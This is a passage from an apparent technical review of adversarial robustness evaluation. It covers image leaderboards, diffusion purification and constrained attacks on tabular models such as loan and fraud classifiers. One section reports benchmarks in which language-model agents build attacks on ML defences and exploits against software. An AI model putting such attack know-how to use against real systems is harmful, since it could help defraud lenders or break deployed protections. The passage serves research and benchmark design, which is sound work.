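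Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, made the most thorough comparison. Their ensembles combine minimum-norm attacks, which, like FAB, look for the smallest harmful change to each image. One run therefore shows how accuracy falls as the budget grows, rather than accuracy at a single budget. A search procedure divided a fixed number of model queries among the attacks to make the ensembles as effective as possible on 17 models. Scionis and colleagues then tested the resulting ensembles on 13 other models, with 1,000 images each.

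| Type of change | Models on which the new ensemble equalled or beat AutoAttack | Mean difference in robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points lower |
| ℓ∞ | 5 of 13 | 0.2 points higher |

These results are for AutoAttack's usual budgets and the largest ensemble, which uses 12,000 queries per image. A lower score means a stronger attack, so the new ensemble seems clearly stronger for ℓ2 changes and slightly weaker for ℓ∞.

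The ℓ2 result matters less for RobustBench than it appears to, because none of the 13 models was trained to resist ℓ2 changes. Twelve were trained for ℓ∞ changes and one for changes to a few pixels. Scionis and colleagues' other 17 models include four CIFAR-10 networks trained for ℓ2, the kind that RobustBench ranks on its ℓ2 leaderboard. The two ensembles gave the same score on three of these, and the new one was 0.1 points higher on the fourth, or one image in 1,000. AutoAttack thus remains about as strong as the newer ensemble on the kind of models RobustBench ranks, though it is weaker on models facing a type of change they weren't trained to resist.

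The new ensembles also contain only gradient-based attacks. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that these ensembles can't properly evaluate defences with masked gradients or non-differentiable parts. A leaderboard that switched to them would lose Square Attack and the warning flag that depends on it. The largest ensemble needs more queries than AutoAttack. On the 13 models under ℓ∞, AutoAttack used from 192 queries per image, for a model with no robustness, to 6,691, for one of the most robust.

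Their criticism of the single budget is stronger. When Scionis and colleagues ranked models with AutoAttack at a range of budgets, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places under ℓ2, and all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two under ℓ∞. Some of this movement is expected because at very small budgets the ranking mostly reflects accuracy on ordinary images. They found only one pair of models under ℓ∞ whose order reversed above the usual budget. Still, a full curve of accuracy against budget would be especially useful for data that has no standard budget.

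### Diffusion purification and the ban on randomness

RobustBench excludes models that give random answers, and we can check that rule against the history of one popular defence, diffusion purification. This defence adds random noise to an incoming image to drown out an attacker's changes, then removes the noise step by step with a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators. An ordinary classifier then labels the result.

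DiffPure, the best-known version, initially had a reported robust accuracy of 71.29% on CIFAR-10, above the 66.56% of RobustBench's 2021 leader. Later researchers reduced this to 51.13%, and *ADBM* (2024) reduced it to 45.83% on 512 images by computing the full gradient and averaging it over many random runs.

*DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) found two faults in the earlier tests. First, the gradients were wrong. Working backwards through every cleaning step takes too much memory, so evaluators used software that recomputes the steps in pieces, and *DiffBreak* found errors in all previous versions of this software. In some cases, rounding made the backward calculation use slightly different time steps from the forward one. Some defences also compare the image with the original during cleaning, and the software left this comparison out of the gradient calculation. Second, earlier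 evaluators averaged over too few random runs, while *DiffBreak* used up to 128.

With correct gradients, AutoAttack did much better than earlier attacks, including those designed for diffusion purification. *DiffAttack* (2023) had added loss terms at intermediate cleaning steps and reported a large improvement over other adaptive attacks, but Kassis and colleagues found that such additions disrupt the search. A tailored attack is therefore not always stronger than a standard one, and part of AutoAttack's apparent weakness came from an error in the code that supplied its gradients.

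The other fault was testing each altered image only once, although an attacker can resubmit an image that doesn't fool the model the first time. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) had already criticised single tests for this reason in *DiffHammer*. They counted the model as failing on an image if it mislabelled that image in any of several runs, typically ten, assuming that a login system would block the attacker after that many attempts. Kassis and colleagues reply that a spammer can resend a message as often as they like.

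Correcting both faults reduced robust accuracy to below 17.19%. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 45.83% in *ADBM*, because it reflects both better gradients and a stricter way of counting. Classifying many cleaned copies and taking a majority vote restored some robustness.

Kassis and colleagues then reduced accuracy to about zero, even with the majority vote, by changing neighbouring pixels together in smooth patterns. But their threat model differs from RobustBench's. It limits how different the image looks, while RobustBench limits the change in each pixel value to 8/255. *TARO* (2026) reports that newer purification methods are substantially more robust to this attack. This evidence is limited because the direct test used only 64 images in each of three trials and averaged over 20 random runs.

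The randomness seems to provide much of the protection. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) gave the attacker the exact random values that the defence would use, and concluded that randomness throughout the purification process is critical to the defence's robustness.

RobustBench's ban looks justified in hindsight. An open leaderboard could have placed DiffPure above the 2021 leader, and specialists needed several attempts to correct the result. Croce and Hein had been more optimistic in 2020. They adapted AutoAttack to randomised models by averaging 20 gradients at each step, and scores fell in all nine of their tests, by more than 10 points in seven. Such a test can expose a weak defence, but a high score proves little if the gradients are wrong or the averages too noisy. Before a leaderboard could admit randomised models, its maintainers would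 have to check the gradient code for each defence and set the number of tries an attacker gets.

### Can AI agents write tailored attacks?

Tailored attacks take expert time, and a leaderboard that relies on volunteers for them will test some entries much harder than others. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured whether language models can build these attacks on their own. They narrowed 612,495 papers to 211 with suitable defences and public code. They could get the code running for only 46 of these papers, which gave them 51 implementations. They added 24 simplified defences from a self-study course, rewritten to be easy to analyse.

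For each defence, an AI agent receives the source code, a way to run the model, 1,000 images and a budget. It must return altered versions of the images. The attack counts as successful if the model's accuracy on the altered images is less than half its accuracy on the originals.

Carlini and colleagues divided the work into the four steps a human attacker would take. The counts are for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model on real defences in their first round of tests.

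| Step | Real defences completed, out of 51 |
|---|---|
| Run the defence on an image in a standard format | 31 |
| Make it differentiable, so that gradients can be computed | 22 |
| Carry out a simple one-step attack | 13 |
| Carry out a full iterative attack | 11 |

Most of the failures came before any attack began. The agents struggled with untidy research code, and no model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow library. When masked gradients pointed the wrong way, Claude 3.7 Sonnet never found the cause. Success rates hardly rose when Carlini and colleagues gave the agents the published paper describing the attack that had broken the defence.

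Scores had risen by the time the benchmark appeared at a conference in July 2025. In the version by Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), a combination of agents broke 87% of the exercise-style defences and 37% of the real ones. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 79% and 30%. Tramèr and colleagues, working by hand, had broken all thirteen defences they examined.

The success criterion affects what these percentages mean for a leaderboard. RobustBench's present leader keeps 73.71% accuracy under attack and 93.68% without one, so an agent would have to push it below 46.84% to succeed, which no known attack does. Some of the 63% of real defences that survived may also be too robust to break by this standard. The criterion is also too coarse for ranking, because the extra attack that moved the top MeanSparse model from first place to second on CIFAR-10 would count as a failure.

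The 2025 figures are probably out of date, because the benchmark's public results page, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, lists no model newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes Claude Mythos Preview as a step-change over earlier models at a related task, attacking ordinary software, including combining several weaknesses into a complete attack. Since the 2025 agents failed mostly at handling code, that improvement should carry over to image defences, although it doesn't show how well a newer model would deal with masked gradients. *Claudini* (2026) reports that AI agents have written attacks on language models that outperform more than 30 existing attacks, and proposes making agent-run attacks the minimum test for any defence.

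Agents would fit fairly easily into RobustBench's existing rules. Anyone can check that an altered image stays within the budget and that the model mislabels it, so it doesn't matter whether a person or a program found it. Maintainers could enter the result as the best known robust accuracy, as they do with attacks from outsiders.

An agent's failure to break a model is much weaker evidence, because a better agent or a longer run might succeed. To use agents for every entry, maintainers would have to test each entry with the same agent and the same amount of computation, and retest older entries whenever they adopted a stronger agent.

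## Defining what an attacker may change in structured data

Croce and colleagues could take RobustBench's pixel budgets from earlier research, but tabular data has no equally accepted budget. Each row of a table describes one case, such as a loan application or a payment, and each column records one property of it. Unlike pixels, which all share one type and scale, columns differ in type, unit and meaning. A slightly altered image is still an image, but a slightly altered row may contain a combination of values that can't occur.

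*Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso, 2022) illustrates the problem with a fraud detector that uses a payment's amount and the device that sent it. It is unclear whether changing $200 to $201, or an Android phone to an iPhone, counts as imperceptible. A fraudster may not care whether a change is imperceptible, because a $2,000 payment that escapes detection is worth more than a $200 one.

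### Mixed types and scales

Models take numbers as input, so developers usually turn a category into a list of 0s with a single 1. In a field with three kinds of housing, (1, 0, 0) might stand for renting and (0, 1, 0) for owning. An attack built for pixels can produce (0.7, 0.3, 0), which doesn't represent any kind of housing.

Distance is also a poor measure of how much a change alters a record's meaning. Under this coding, a switch between any two categories has the same length, √2 (about 1.41). *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning via a Systematic Literature Review* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an applicant whose status changes from employed to unemployed. Only one field changes, but a lender might now be right to refuse the loan. Limiting an attacker to a few changed fields therefore doesn't preserve the true label the way a small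 pixel budget does for images.

Numeric fields need rescaling, since otherwise changes in income, measured in euros, would outweigh changes in age, measured in years. A common method divides each change by the field's range. *CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) allows a change of 1/30 of the range. If ages run from 18 to 78 and incomes from 0 to 300,000, an attacker may alter the age by 2 years and the income by 10,000. Adding one applicant who earns 9 million to the data raises the income allowance to 300,000 for everyone.

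Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, use an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 on all their datasets, arguing that this norm suits both numeric and categorical fields. If every column runs from 0 to 1, an attacker can move one numeric field by up to half its range. But the attacker can't change any one-hot encoded category, because that moves two columns by 1 each, an ℓ2 distance of about 1.41, unless those columns are scaled differently. A budget is therefore hard to interpret without the exact encoding and scaling.

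### Fields the attacker can't set

Some fields are immutable, either by nature, like a date of birth, or because the attacker has no access to them. Attacks designed for images do not account for this constraint. *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (He and Ouyang, 2024) counted how many of the adversarial examples in its tests altered a person's race or sex.

An attacker can change other fields in only one direction. Someone who controls a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) can open extra connections but can't undo those already made. A malware author can usually add a call to a system function more safely than remove one.

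Whether a field is immutable also depends on the attacker's resources. A borrower can't edit a credit agency's records, but Kireev and colleagues describe borrowers who raise their score by paying someone with a good credit history to share an account with them, which makes the score expensive to change rather than fixed.

The system may also compute some fields itself. A lender might ask for income and debts, then calculate their ratio before running the model. In *Tabular Bench*, Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) introduce TabularBench, a robustness leaderboard for tabular models, and point out that such calculations are often secret, so an attacker may not know which extra fields exist. An evaluator has to recompute the computed fields after every change, or the test will include rows that the lender's system could never produce.

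### Domain constraints and a loan example

A domain constraint is a rule that every real input satisfies. Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, identified such rules in a dataset from the lender Lending Club. One of them links the monthly instalment I to the amount borrowed L, the monthly interest rate R and the number of months T:

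$$I=\frac{L\,R\,(1+R)^T}{(1+R)^T-1}$$

A loan of 10,000 over 36 months at 12% a year has a monthly rate of 0.01 and an instalment of 332.14. An attacker who wants to change the amount or the term must change the instalment too.

| Change | Amount | Months | Instalment | Possible row? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 36 | 332.14 | Yes |
| Amount only | 9,000 | 36 | 332.14 | No |
| Amount and instalment | 9,000 | 36 | 298.93 | Yes |
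| Term and instalment | 10,000 | 60 | 222.44 | Yes |

None of the four linked fields can change alone. A budget of one changed field would therefore make the model look perfectly robust to changes in the loan's terms. The rule also needs a tolerance, because the formula gives 332.1431 and lenders round to the cent. A check for exact equality would reject real loans.

The instalment rule is non-linear. Linear rules are simpler, such as the rule that a web address is at least as long as the host name inside it. If-then rules apply only in some cases, such as the rule that a web address containing "http" must also contain a slash. The four datasets that Simonetto and colleagues used in 2021 have very different mixtures of these rules.

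| Dataset | Linear rules | Non-linear rules | If-then rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans (LCLD) | 3 | 7 | 0 |
| Botnet traffic (CTU-13) | 326 | 34 | 0 |
| Malware | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Phishing addresses (URL) | 7 | 0 | 7 |

Simonetto and colleagues express all of these in one small language, which combines arithmetic and comparisons with "and" and "or". The if-then rule becomes "the address contains no 'http', or it contains a slash". A rule can also refer to a field's original value, so the language can require that a field only increase.

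With Ω for the full set of rules and ε for the budget, the perturbation set for an input x becomes:

$$\Delta(x)=\{\delta:\ \|\delta\|\le\varepsilon\ \text{ and }\ x+\delta\ \text{satisfies}\ \Omega\}$$

Each row has its own perturbation set, because a change that is valid for one loan may be impossible for another.

An attack that ignores the data's constraints can produce meaningless results. On the botnet data, ordinary projected gradient descent made a neural network misclassify all 389 malicious examples, but none of the altered rows satisfied the constraints. Counting these rows as successes would make the network appear to have no robustness, while discarding them would make it appear perfectly robust. An attack that took the constraints into account succeeded on all 389.

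The rules for the phishing data are easier to satisfy. An attack on a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) produced valid rows for 84% of the addresses without using the rules, but it produced rows that were both valid and misclassified for only 8.5%.

### Where the rules come from

Simonetto and colleagues worked out their rules from the meaning of each field. This takes domain knowledge and limits the choice of data. For TabularBench, they looked for public, real-world datasets with two classes and known or inferable rules, and found only five.

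Ben-Tov and colleagues instead extract rules from the data with a database tool, which looks for combinations that almost never occur in any pair of rows. On loan data, such a tool might find that if two loans have the same rate and term, the smaller one never has the higher instalment. Suppose the training data contains a loan of 9,500 over 36 months at 12%, with an instalment of 315.54. The impossible row above, with 9,000 borrowed and an instalment of 332.14, would break the rule. But the tool would never find the formula for instalments, so it would accept a wrong instalment that fell between those of neighbouring loans.

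A set of rules is complete if every real row satisfies it, and sound if every row that satisfies it could be real. Ben-Tov and colleagues estimate completeness as the share of unseen real rows that pass. To estimate soundness, they take rows that pass, alter them to break a rule known to be true, and count how often the altered rows fail the extracted rules.

Unsound rules make models look too weak by counting impossible rows as successful attacks, while models look too strong if the rules are incomplete and forbid changes that a real attacker could make. Handwritten rules can be incomplete too. TabularBench limits each loan field to the range of values in the training data, so it would reject a genuine application if the loan were slightly larger than any in that data.

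### Why a valid row may match no real object

Even a row that satisfies every known rule may not correspond to anything an attacker can build. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the problem space of real objects, such as programs, from the feature space of the lists of numbers that a model receives. A feature mapping φ turns an object z into its features x = φ(z).

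For images, the input space and the feature space are nearly the same, since an attacker can set each pixel directly. For software, the mapping from programs to features usually can't be reversed, because many programs can share the same features and some combinations of features belong to no program. The mapping also has no useful gradient, so an attacker who knows which features to change still has to search for program edits that change them.

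Pierazzi and colleagues require anyone designing an attack on real objects to specify four things. Their examples mostly concern software, but each has a counterpart in a loan application.

| Requirement | Software | Loan application |
|---|---|---|
| Available transformations: the edits an attacker can make | Add code but not remove it | Request another amount or term |
| Preserved semantics: what must stay the same | The program still does its harm | The borrower still gets a useful loan |
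| Plausibility: the result looks genuine to a person | The code looks handwritten | The income fits the occupation |
| Robustness to preprocessing: the change survives automatic cleaning | Removal of unused code doesn't undo it | Rounding the amount doesn't undo it |

Edits also have consequences that the attacker didn't want. To add a call to a system function, a malware author may have to supply parameters and import other code, and each addition can alter further features. Pierazzi and colleagues call these side-effect features and write them as η. If the attacker wanted the change δ, a sequence of edits T actually produces:

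$$\varphi(T(z))=x+\delta+\eta$$

The side effects can help the attacker or undo the attack, and for software they are generally impossible to calculate in advance. The same edit can have different side effects in different programs.

Pierazzi and colleagues prove that an attack on a real object can exist only if an attack exists in feature space under the rules Ω. The reverse holds if the attacker can produce every feature change that Ω permits. This condition is realistic for pixels but rarely for programs.

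This result means that a leaderboard score no longer bounds robust accuracy against real objects, which is what users care about. If Ω and the budget exclude no real change, true robust accuracy in feature space is no higher than robust accuracy against real objects. But an attack measures only an upper bound on the feature-space figure. The score can therefore be too low, because some successful changes cannot be carried out, or too high, because the attack missed others. To get a rigorous upper bound, the maintainers would have to build the altered objects and test the model on them.

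### Three ways to set a budget

The rules determine which rows are possible, but not how much an attacker will change or spend. Benchmark builders have limited the size of the change, the number of changed fields or the attacker's spending. These three measures can give completely different results, as some changes to a home-loan application show. Kireev and colleagues assigned the costs, and the distances assume a credit score between 0 and 1 and the usual coding of categories.

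| Change | Scaled ℓ2 distance | Fields changed | Assigned cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit score from 0.50 to 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 | $10,000 |
| Credit score from 0.90 to 0.95 | 0.05 | 1 | $10,000 |
| Weekday of the application | 1.41 | 1 | $0.10 |
| Level of education | 1.41 | 1 | $1,000 |

The two credit-score changes in the table cost the same because each requires sharing one account with someone who has a perfect score. Kireev and colleagues assume that this moves the borrower's score halfway from its current value to 1.

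A norm on scaled fields treats changes that cover the same share of each field's range as equally difficult or equally noticeable. *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (2019) instead gives more weight to fields that an expert is more likely to inspect. According to *TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025), the 2019 paper's attack estimates these weights from each field's correlation with the outcome. The attack therefore assumes that experts look most closely at the most predictive fields.

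Counting changed fields ignores the size of each change and assumes that all fields are equally hard to change. Ben-Tov and colleagues combine count and size by capping each numeric change and then trying to alter as few fields as possible. This avoids the worst problems of using either measure alone, but they present it only as a stand-in for the attacker's effort.

There is little evidence that any of these measures matches what people notice. Simonetto and colleagues state in both of their 2024 papers that nobody had tested the proposed measures of imperceptibility against human judgement or compared them with one another. They chose the ℓ2 norm because it was well established. Dyrmishi and colleagues reviewed 53 papers on tabular attacks and found that 23 focused on whether altered rows were feasible, but only one on whether they looked plausible.

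Researchers have tried using statistical methods instead of human judges. *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2025) shows that a standard gradient attack produces rows that visibly depart from the distribution of the original data. *Addressing Key Challenges of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Tabular Domain* (2024) notes that earlier studies asked experts to examine only a few important fields, and proposes anomaly detection instead. An anomaly detector can check whole rows with little effort, but its results don't establish what a human reviewer, such as a loan officer, would notice.

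### Costs and gains

Kireev and colleagues limit the attacker's costs instead of distance. Each change to a field has a cost, and the total must stay within a fixed budget. Raising a value can cost a different amount from lowering it.

They also consider an attacker who spends more when there is more to gain. If g is the gain from a successful attack, c its cost and τ the smallest acceptable profit, the attacker proceeds only when:

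$$g-c\ge\tau$$

In their fraud example, faking the device type costs $0.10, a new email address $0.20 and another type of payment card $20. With a fixed budget of $10, a fraudster could never change the card. A fraudster who accepts any profit would change all three for a $200 payment and keep $179.70, but would not change the card for a $15 payment.

On the home-loan data, training a model against attackers with a fixed budget gave little protection against profit-seeking ones, and in some settings it increased their profit. Training against profit-seeking attackers improved robustness to both kinds. A leaderboard that tests only a fixed cost budget could therefore rank a defence highly even if it fails against profit-seeking attackers.

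Kireev and colleagues took the prices of payment cards, SIM cards and Twitter accounts from darknet markets, but they chose others only for illustration, including $1,000 for a fake diploma and $10,000 for sharing a credit account. They note that a defender needs only a lower bound on the attacker's costs, since a model that is robust at those costs stays robust if attacks are more expensive. The defender still needs a basis for that bound, though, and market prices change.

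They also left out fields that depend on one another and treated the rest as independent. The loan example breaks that assumption because the instalment depends on the amount. A benchmark could keep their cost function and add the domain constraints, counting the borrower's change to the amount but not the lender's recalculation of the instalment.

A harder problem is whether the original label stays correct after a change. Kireev and colleagues don't require this, and argue that any feasible, affordable change that achieves the attacker's goal is a threat. That works for fraud, since a stolen payment remains stolen whatever device sends it, but less well for loans. A borrower who would have defaulted on a loan of 10,000 might repay one of 9,000, so approving the smaller loan could be correct. The dataset records only what happened to the original loan, so nobody can check whether the smaller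 one would have been repaid.

### What to put in writing

A benchmark builder should settle these questions before choosing an attack, because an attack needs a defined perturbation set to search. The second column gives one possible set of answers for a loan leaderboard.

| Question | Possible answer for loans |
|---|---|
| Who is the attacker, and what do they want? | A borrower who would default and wants approval |
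| What does the attacker know? | The model and all the rules, as in a white-box test |
| Which fields can they change, and in which direction? | Stated purpose and email address freely, term upwards only, credit score never |
| Which fields does the system compute? | The instalment, recalculated after every change |
| Which rules must each row satisfy, and how exactly? | The instalment formula, to the nearest cent |
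| How are fields encoded and scaled? | Fixed ranges published with the data, not recalculated for each model |
| What limits the attacker? | $50, using a dated price list, with results at $10 and $200 as well |
| When does the original label still apply? | Only for changes that a credit expert judges irrelevant to repayment |
| Who confirms that a row could be real? | The maintainers, by filling in the application form with the altered values |

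The rules for what an attacker may change should be written as code as well as prose. The TabularBench paper gives its loan dataset 28 fields and 9 relationship rules in the main text, but 47 fields and 10 rules in the appendix. Splitting categories into separate columns may explain the extra fields, but not the extra rule. But TabularBench lets users load the rules with the data, so two research groups can test their altered rows against the same definition.

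## Building a standard attack for tabular data

Once the rules for a valid row are written as code, an attack can follow them during its search, so the evaluator doesn't have to discard impossible rows afterwards. Simonetto and colleagues built such an attack in stages. They added constraints to projected gradient descent (CPGD), made its settings automatic (CAPGD), and combined the result with a genetic search (MOEVA) in an ensemble called Constrained Adaptive Attack (CAA). They propose CAA as the minimum test for new tabular defences, as AutoAttack is for images.

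### Turning rules into penalties

A gradient attack needs information about how far a row is from satisfying a rule and which way to move it, and a yes-or-no check provides neither. *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2023) lists a penalty for each kind of rule. The penalty is zero when the row satisfies the rule and grows with the size of the violation.

| Rule | Penalty |
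|---|---|
| a is at most b | max(0, a − b) |
| a equals b | the absolute difference between a and b |
| Two rules must both hold | the sum of their penalties |
| At least one of two rules must hold | the smaller of their penalties |

In the loan data, for example, a borrower's open accounts can't outnumber their total accounts. A row with 8 open accounts and 10 in total has a penalty of max(0, 8 − 10) = 0. If the attack raises the open accounts to 12, the penalty is 2. The penalty's gradient is then +1 for open accounts and −1 for total accounts, so a step against the gradient lowers open accounts and raises total accounts.

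CPGD subtracts the penalties from the classification loss ℓ that an ordinary attack would increase. For a model h, a row x with true label y, and rules ω₁, ω₂ and so on, each iteration computes:

$$x_{k+1}=R\Big(P\big(x_k+\eta_k\big[\nabla \ell(h(x_k),y)-\textstyle\sum_i\nabla\,\mathrm{penalty}(x_k,\omega_i)\big]\big)\Big)$$

The step of size η moves the row towards a wrong answer and away from broken rules. P then brings the row back within the budget, and R repairs it by recalculating every field that a rule defines as a formula of other fields. If a step lowers a 36-month loan at 12% from 10,000 to 9,900, the repair lowers the instalment from 332.14 to 328.82. Because the repair comes last, it can push the row over the budget again, so CAA rechecks the distance before counting a success.

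### From CPGD to CAPGD

CPGD rarely succeeds, because the gradients of the loss and the penalties often point in different directions. Its steps also shrink too quickly. In the 2024 experiments, CPGD ran for ten iterations, and for a run of that length its schedule starts with a step of a tenth of the budget and divides the step size by ten at each iteration. If each gradient is scaled to length one, as is common in ℓ2 attacks, all ten steps together cover only about a ninth of the budget.

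CAPGD makes four changes to CPGD. The first two, an adaptive step size and momentum, come from Auto-PGD. CAPGD also runs from two starting points, the original row and a random point within the budget, in case one leads only to invalid rows. Finally, it repairs the row at every iteration. Simonetto and colleagues describe this as new, although their formula for CPGD also contains the repair. The only setting left to choose is the number of iterations.

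Across 20 neural networks, CPGD fooled the models on 132 rows. CAPGD succeeded on all of these and on 6,597 others where every earlier gradient attack in the comparison failed.

Simonetto and colleagues then removed one component of the attack at a time. The table gives the accuracy under attack of TabNet, one of the networks, on three datasets, so higher accuracy means a weaker attack.

| Component removed | Phishing addresses | Loans | Intensive-care patients |
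|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.3% | 6.3% | 10.2% |
| Repair at each iteration | 19.2% | 30.4% | 10.1% |
| Start from the original row | 27.6% | 33.1% | 20.7% |
| Start from a random point | 29.7% | 10.8% | 17.5% |
| Adaptive step size | 34.4% | 7.3% | 42.3% |

Repair matters only for the loan data, where several fields follow exact formulas. The adaptive step size matters most for the patient data and hardly at all for the loan data. A designer who tuned the attack on only one dataset could easily have dropped a component that matters for another.

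In *FraudBench*, Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026) give independent evidence for repairing rows during the search. They ran CAPGD on Lending Club loans without constraints and filtered out the impossible rows afterwards, which left an average of 3.7 valid successes. Recalculating the instalment after every step raised the average to 2,071.0 with the same budget. Also freezing the fields that a borrower can't change raised it to 2,832.3, because every altered row was now valid.

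Freezing fields had the opposite effect on a dataset of online payments. The repair turned mixed categories into real ones by setting the largest value to 1 and the rest to 0, which raised the number of valid successes from 0 to 93.7. Freezing the fields that a fraudster can't change then cut it to 4.3, because the model relied mostly on those fields.

### Genetic search and the combined attack

MOEVA needs no gradient. It keeps a population of altered versions of a row, combines and mutates them to produce offspring, and selects the best for the next generation. Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, describe its three objectives:

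- lower the model's probability for the correct answer
- keep the altered row close to the original
- reduce the total penalty for broken rules

MOEVA treats these objectives as separate goals and keeps candidates that trade them off in different ways. Combining them into a single sum would require weights, and poorly chosen weights could favour valid rows that don't fool the model. With its default settings, MOEVA produces 100 offspring in each of 100 generations, so it evaluates about 10,000 altered versions of each row. CAPGD, by comparison, takes ten steps from each of two starting points.

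CAA combines the two attacks the way AutoAttack combines its four. It sets aside the rows the model already gets wrong, runs CAPGD on the rest, and runs MOEVA only on the rows where CAPGD fails. An attack succeeds if the altered row satisfies all the rules, stays within the budget and gets a wrong label. An invalid row counts as correctly classified.

### The 2024 experiments

Simonetto and colleagues tested CAA on four datasets, covering phishing addresses, loans, botnet traffic and intensive-care patients. They trained five kinds of neural network on each dataset and limited perturbations to an ℓ2 norm of 0.5. They attacked only rows from the critical class, such as phishing addresses or patients who died, so the accuracies below cover only that class.

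| Dataset and model | Unaltered rows | CAPGD | MOEVA | CAA | Time, MOEVA | Time, CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing, TabTransformer | 93.6% | 10.9% | 18.2% | 8.9% | 75 s | 17 s |
| Loans, VIME | 67.0% | 2.6% | 24.1% | 2.4% | 49 s | 13 s |
| Loans, STG | 66.4% | 55.5% | 55.4% | 53.6% | 60 s | 57 s |
| Botnet, VIME | 95.1% | 95.1% | 40.8% | 40.8% | 107 s | 116 s |
| Botnet, TabNet | 96.1% | 96.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 157 s | 182 s |
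| Patients, TabNet | 79.7% | 10.2% | 13.9% | 5.3% | 77 s | 25 s |

CAPGD was the stronger component on ten of the 20 models and MOEVA on eight. They also succeeded on different rows. CAPGD alone fooled the models on 477 rows and MOEVA alone on 953, while an older search called BF* added only five that both had missed. BF* still lowered accuracy the most on one model, STG on loans, to 53.0%. CAA was best or tied for best on the other 19.

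Running CAPGD, the gradient attack, first made CAA up to five times faster than MOEVA. It saved no time on the botnet dataset, which has 360 rules, because CAPGD failed on every row for all five networks. An evaluator using only a gradient attack would have concluded that these networks were perfectly robust.

A large gap between the two kinds of attack is therefore normal for tabular data. If RobustBench's warning threshold of 0.2 points were applied to the gap between CAPGD and CAA, it would flag 16 of the 20 models, although none of them has a defence that might mask gradients.

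### Signs of an incomplete search

Running the attack for more generations made no difference to 16 of the 20 models, but it greatly changed some botnet results. The RLN network's accuracy was 94.0% under the default attack, but it fell below 40% when Simonetto and colleagues doubled the number of generations, and to zero when they used 1,000. TabTransformer and STG stayed at 95.3%, the same as on unaltered rows. They may be robust, or the search may be unable to find valid rows that fool them, and nobody has a certificate that would show which is true.

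The results for larger budgets show more directly that CAA misses adversarial examples. A larger budget permits every change that a smaller one does, so true robust accuracy can't rise with the budget. Yet STG's robust accuracy on the loan data rose from 38.5% at a budget of 1 to 48.9% at a budget of 5, so the attack at 5 must have missed rows that the attack at 1 had shown to be vulnerable. CAPGD's first step is twice the budget, which may carry it too far when the budget is large. A maintainer could prevent this by carrying the successful adversarial examples from each budget over to the next larger one.

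### Tree ensembles

A decision tree checks a series of conditions, such as whether income exceeds 40,000, and its output changes only when a value crosses a threshold. An ensemble of trees therefore has a gradient of zero almost everywhere. RobustBench excludes such models, but a tabular leaderboard that did the same would lose some of the most widely used models, including tree ensembles built with XGBoost.

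CAPGD can't run on tree models, so CAA uses only MOEVA on them. Djilani and colleagues tested CAA on XGBoost, a random forest, two foundation models and several ordinary networks. STG was the most robust of the ordinary networks.

| Model | Loans: unaltered, CAA | Phishing: unaltered, CAA | Patients: unaltered, CAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 67.9%, 10.3% | 97.4%, 16.3% | 80.4%, 35.7% |
| Random forest | 64.6%, 27.5% | 95.9%, 48.3% | 49.3%, 11.0% |
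| TabPFNv2 (foundation model) | 59.7%, 9.0% | 97.1%, 25.2% | 70.7%, 30.8% |
| TabICL (foundation model) | 59.6%, 10.2% | 96.7%, 20.2% | 75.5%, 30.5% |
| STG (neural network) | 66.0%, 52.6% | 93.3%, 56.9% | 77.6%, 63.6% |

The search works on trees, but it can miss many successful attacks and make them look much more robust than they are. Djilani and colleagues also tested each model on the altered rows that CAA had made for the others. On the loan data, the random forest kept 27.5% accuracy under the attack aimed at it, but only 6.5% on rows made for the VIME network. An attack aimed at a model should do at least as well as rows made for another model, and Athalye and colleagues used the same comparison to expose failing attacks on image defences. The VIME rows come from the same data and follow the same rules and budget, so the forest's robust accuracy is at most 6.5%. Adding such rows to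 the standard attack would take almost no extra computation, since a leaderboard already has them from its other entries.

Zeng and colleagues attacked XGBoost with two black-box methods from image research, Square Attack and HopSkipJump, the second of which uses only the predicted label. They scored the model from 0 to 1 on how well it ranked frauds above legitimate payments. On one set of card payments it scored 0.774 under Square Attack and 0.002 under HopSkipJump, though the two attacks gave roughly similar scores on two other datasets. Part of the gap may arise because HopSkipJump looks for the smallest successful change and doesn't by itself keep that change within a fixed budget. Square Attack is also an odd choice for tables because it alters blocks of neighbouring pixels, and neighbouring columns in a table may be unrelated.

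Several groups have adapted attacks like HopSkipJump, which need only the model's decisions, to tabular data. These attacks would give a leaderboard a second way to test tree models. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026) adds constraints to HopSkipJump and the related Boundary Attack, with little effect on run time. *Boundary on the Table* (2025) presents another attack of this kind.

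### Foundation models that read the training rows

A tabular foundation model learns from many synthetic tables before it receives any real data. To classify a loan, it takes in the new application and up to 10,000 past loans with their outcomes, called the context, and predicts the outcome without further training. Djilani and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows the model's weights and its context, but can change only the new application's row.

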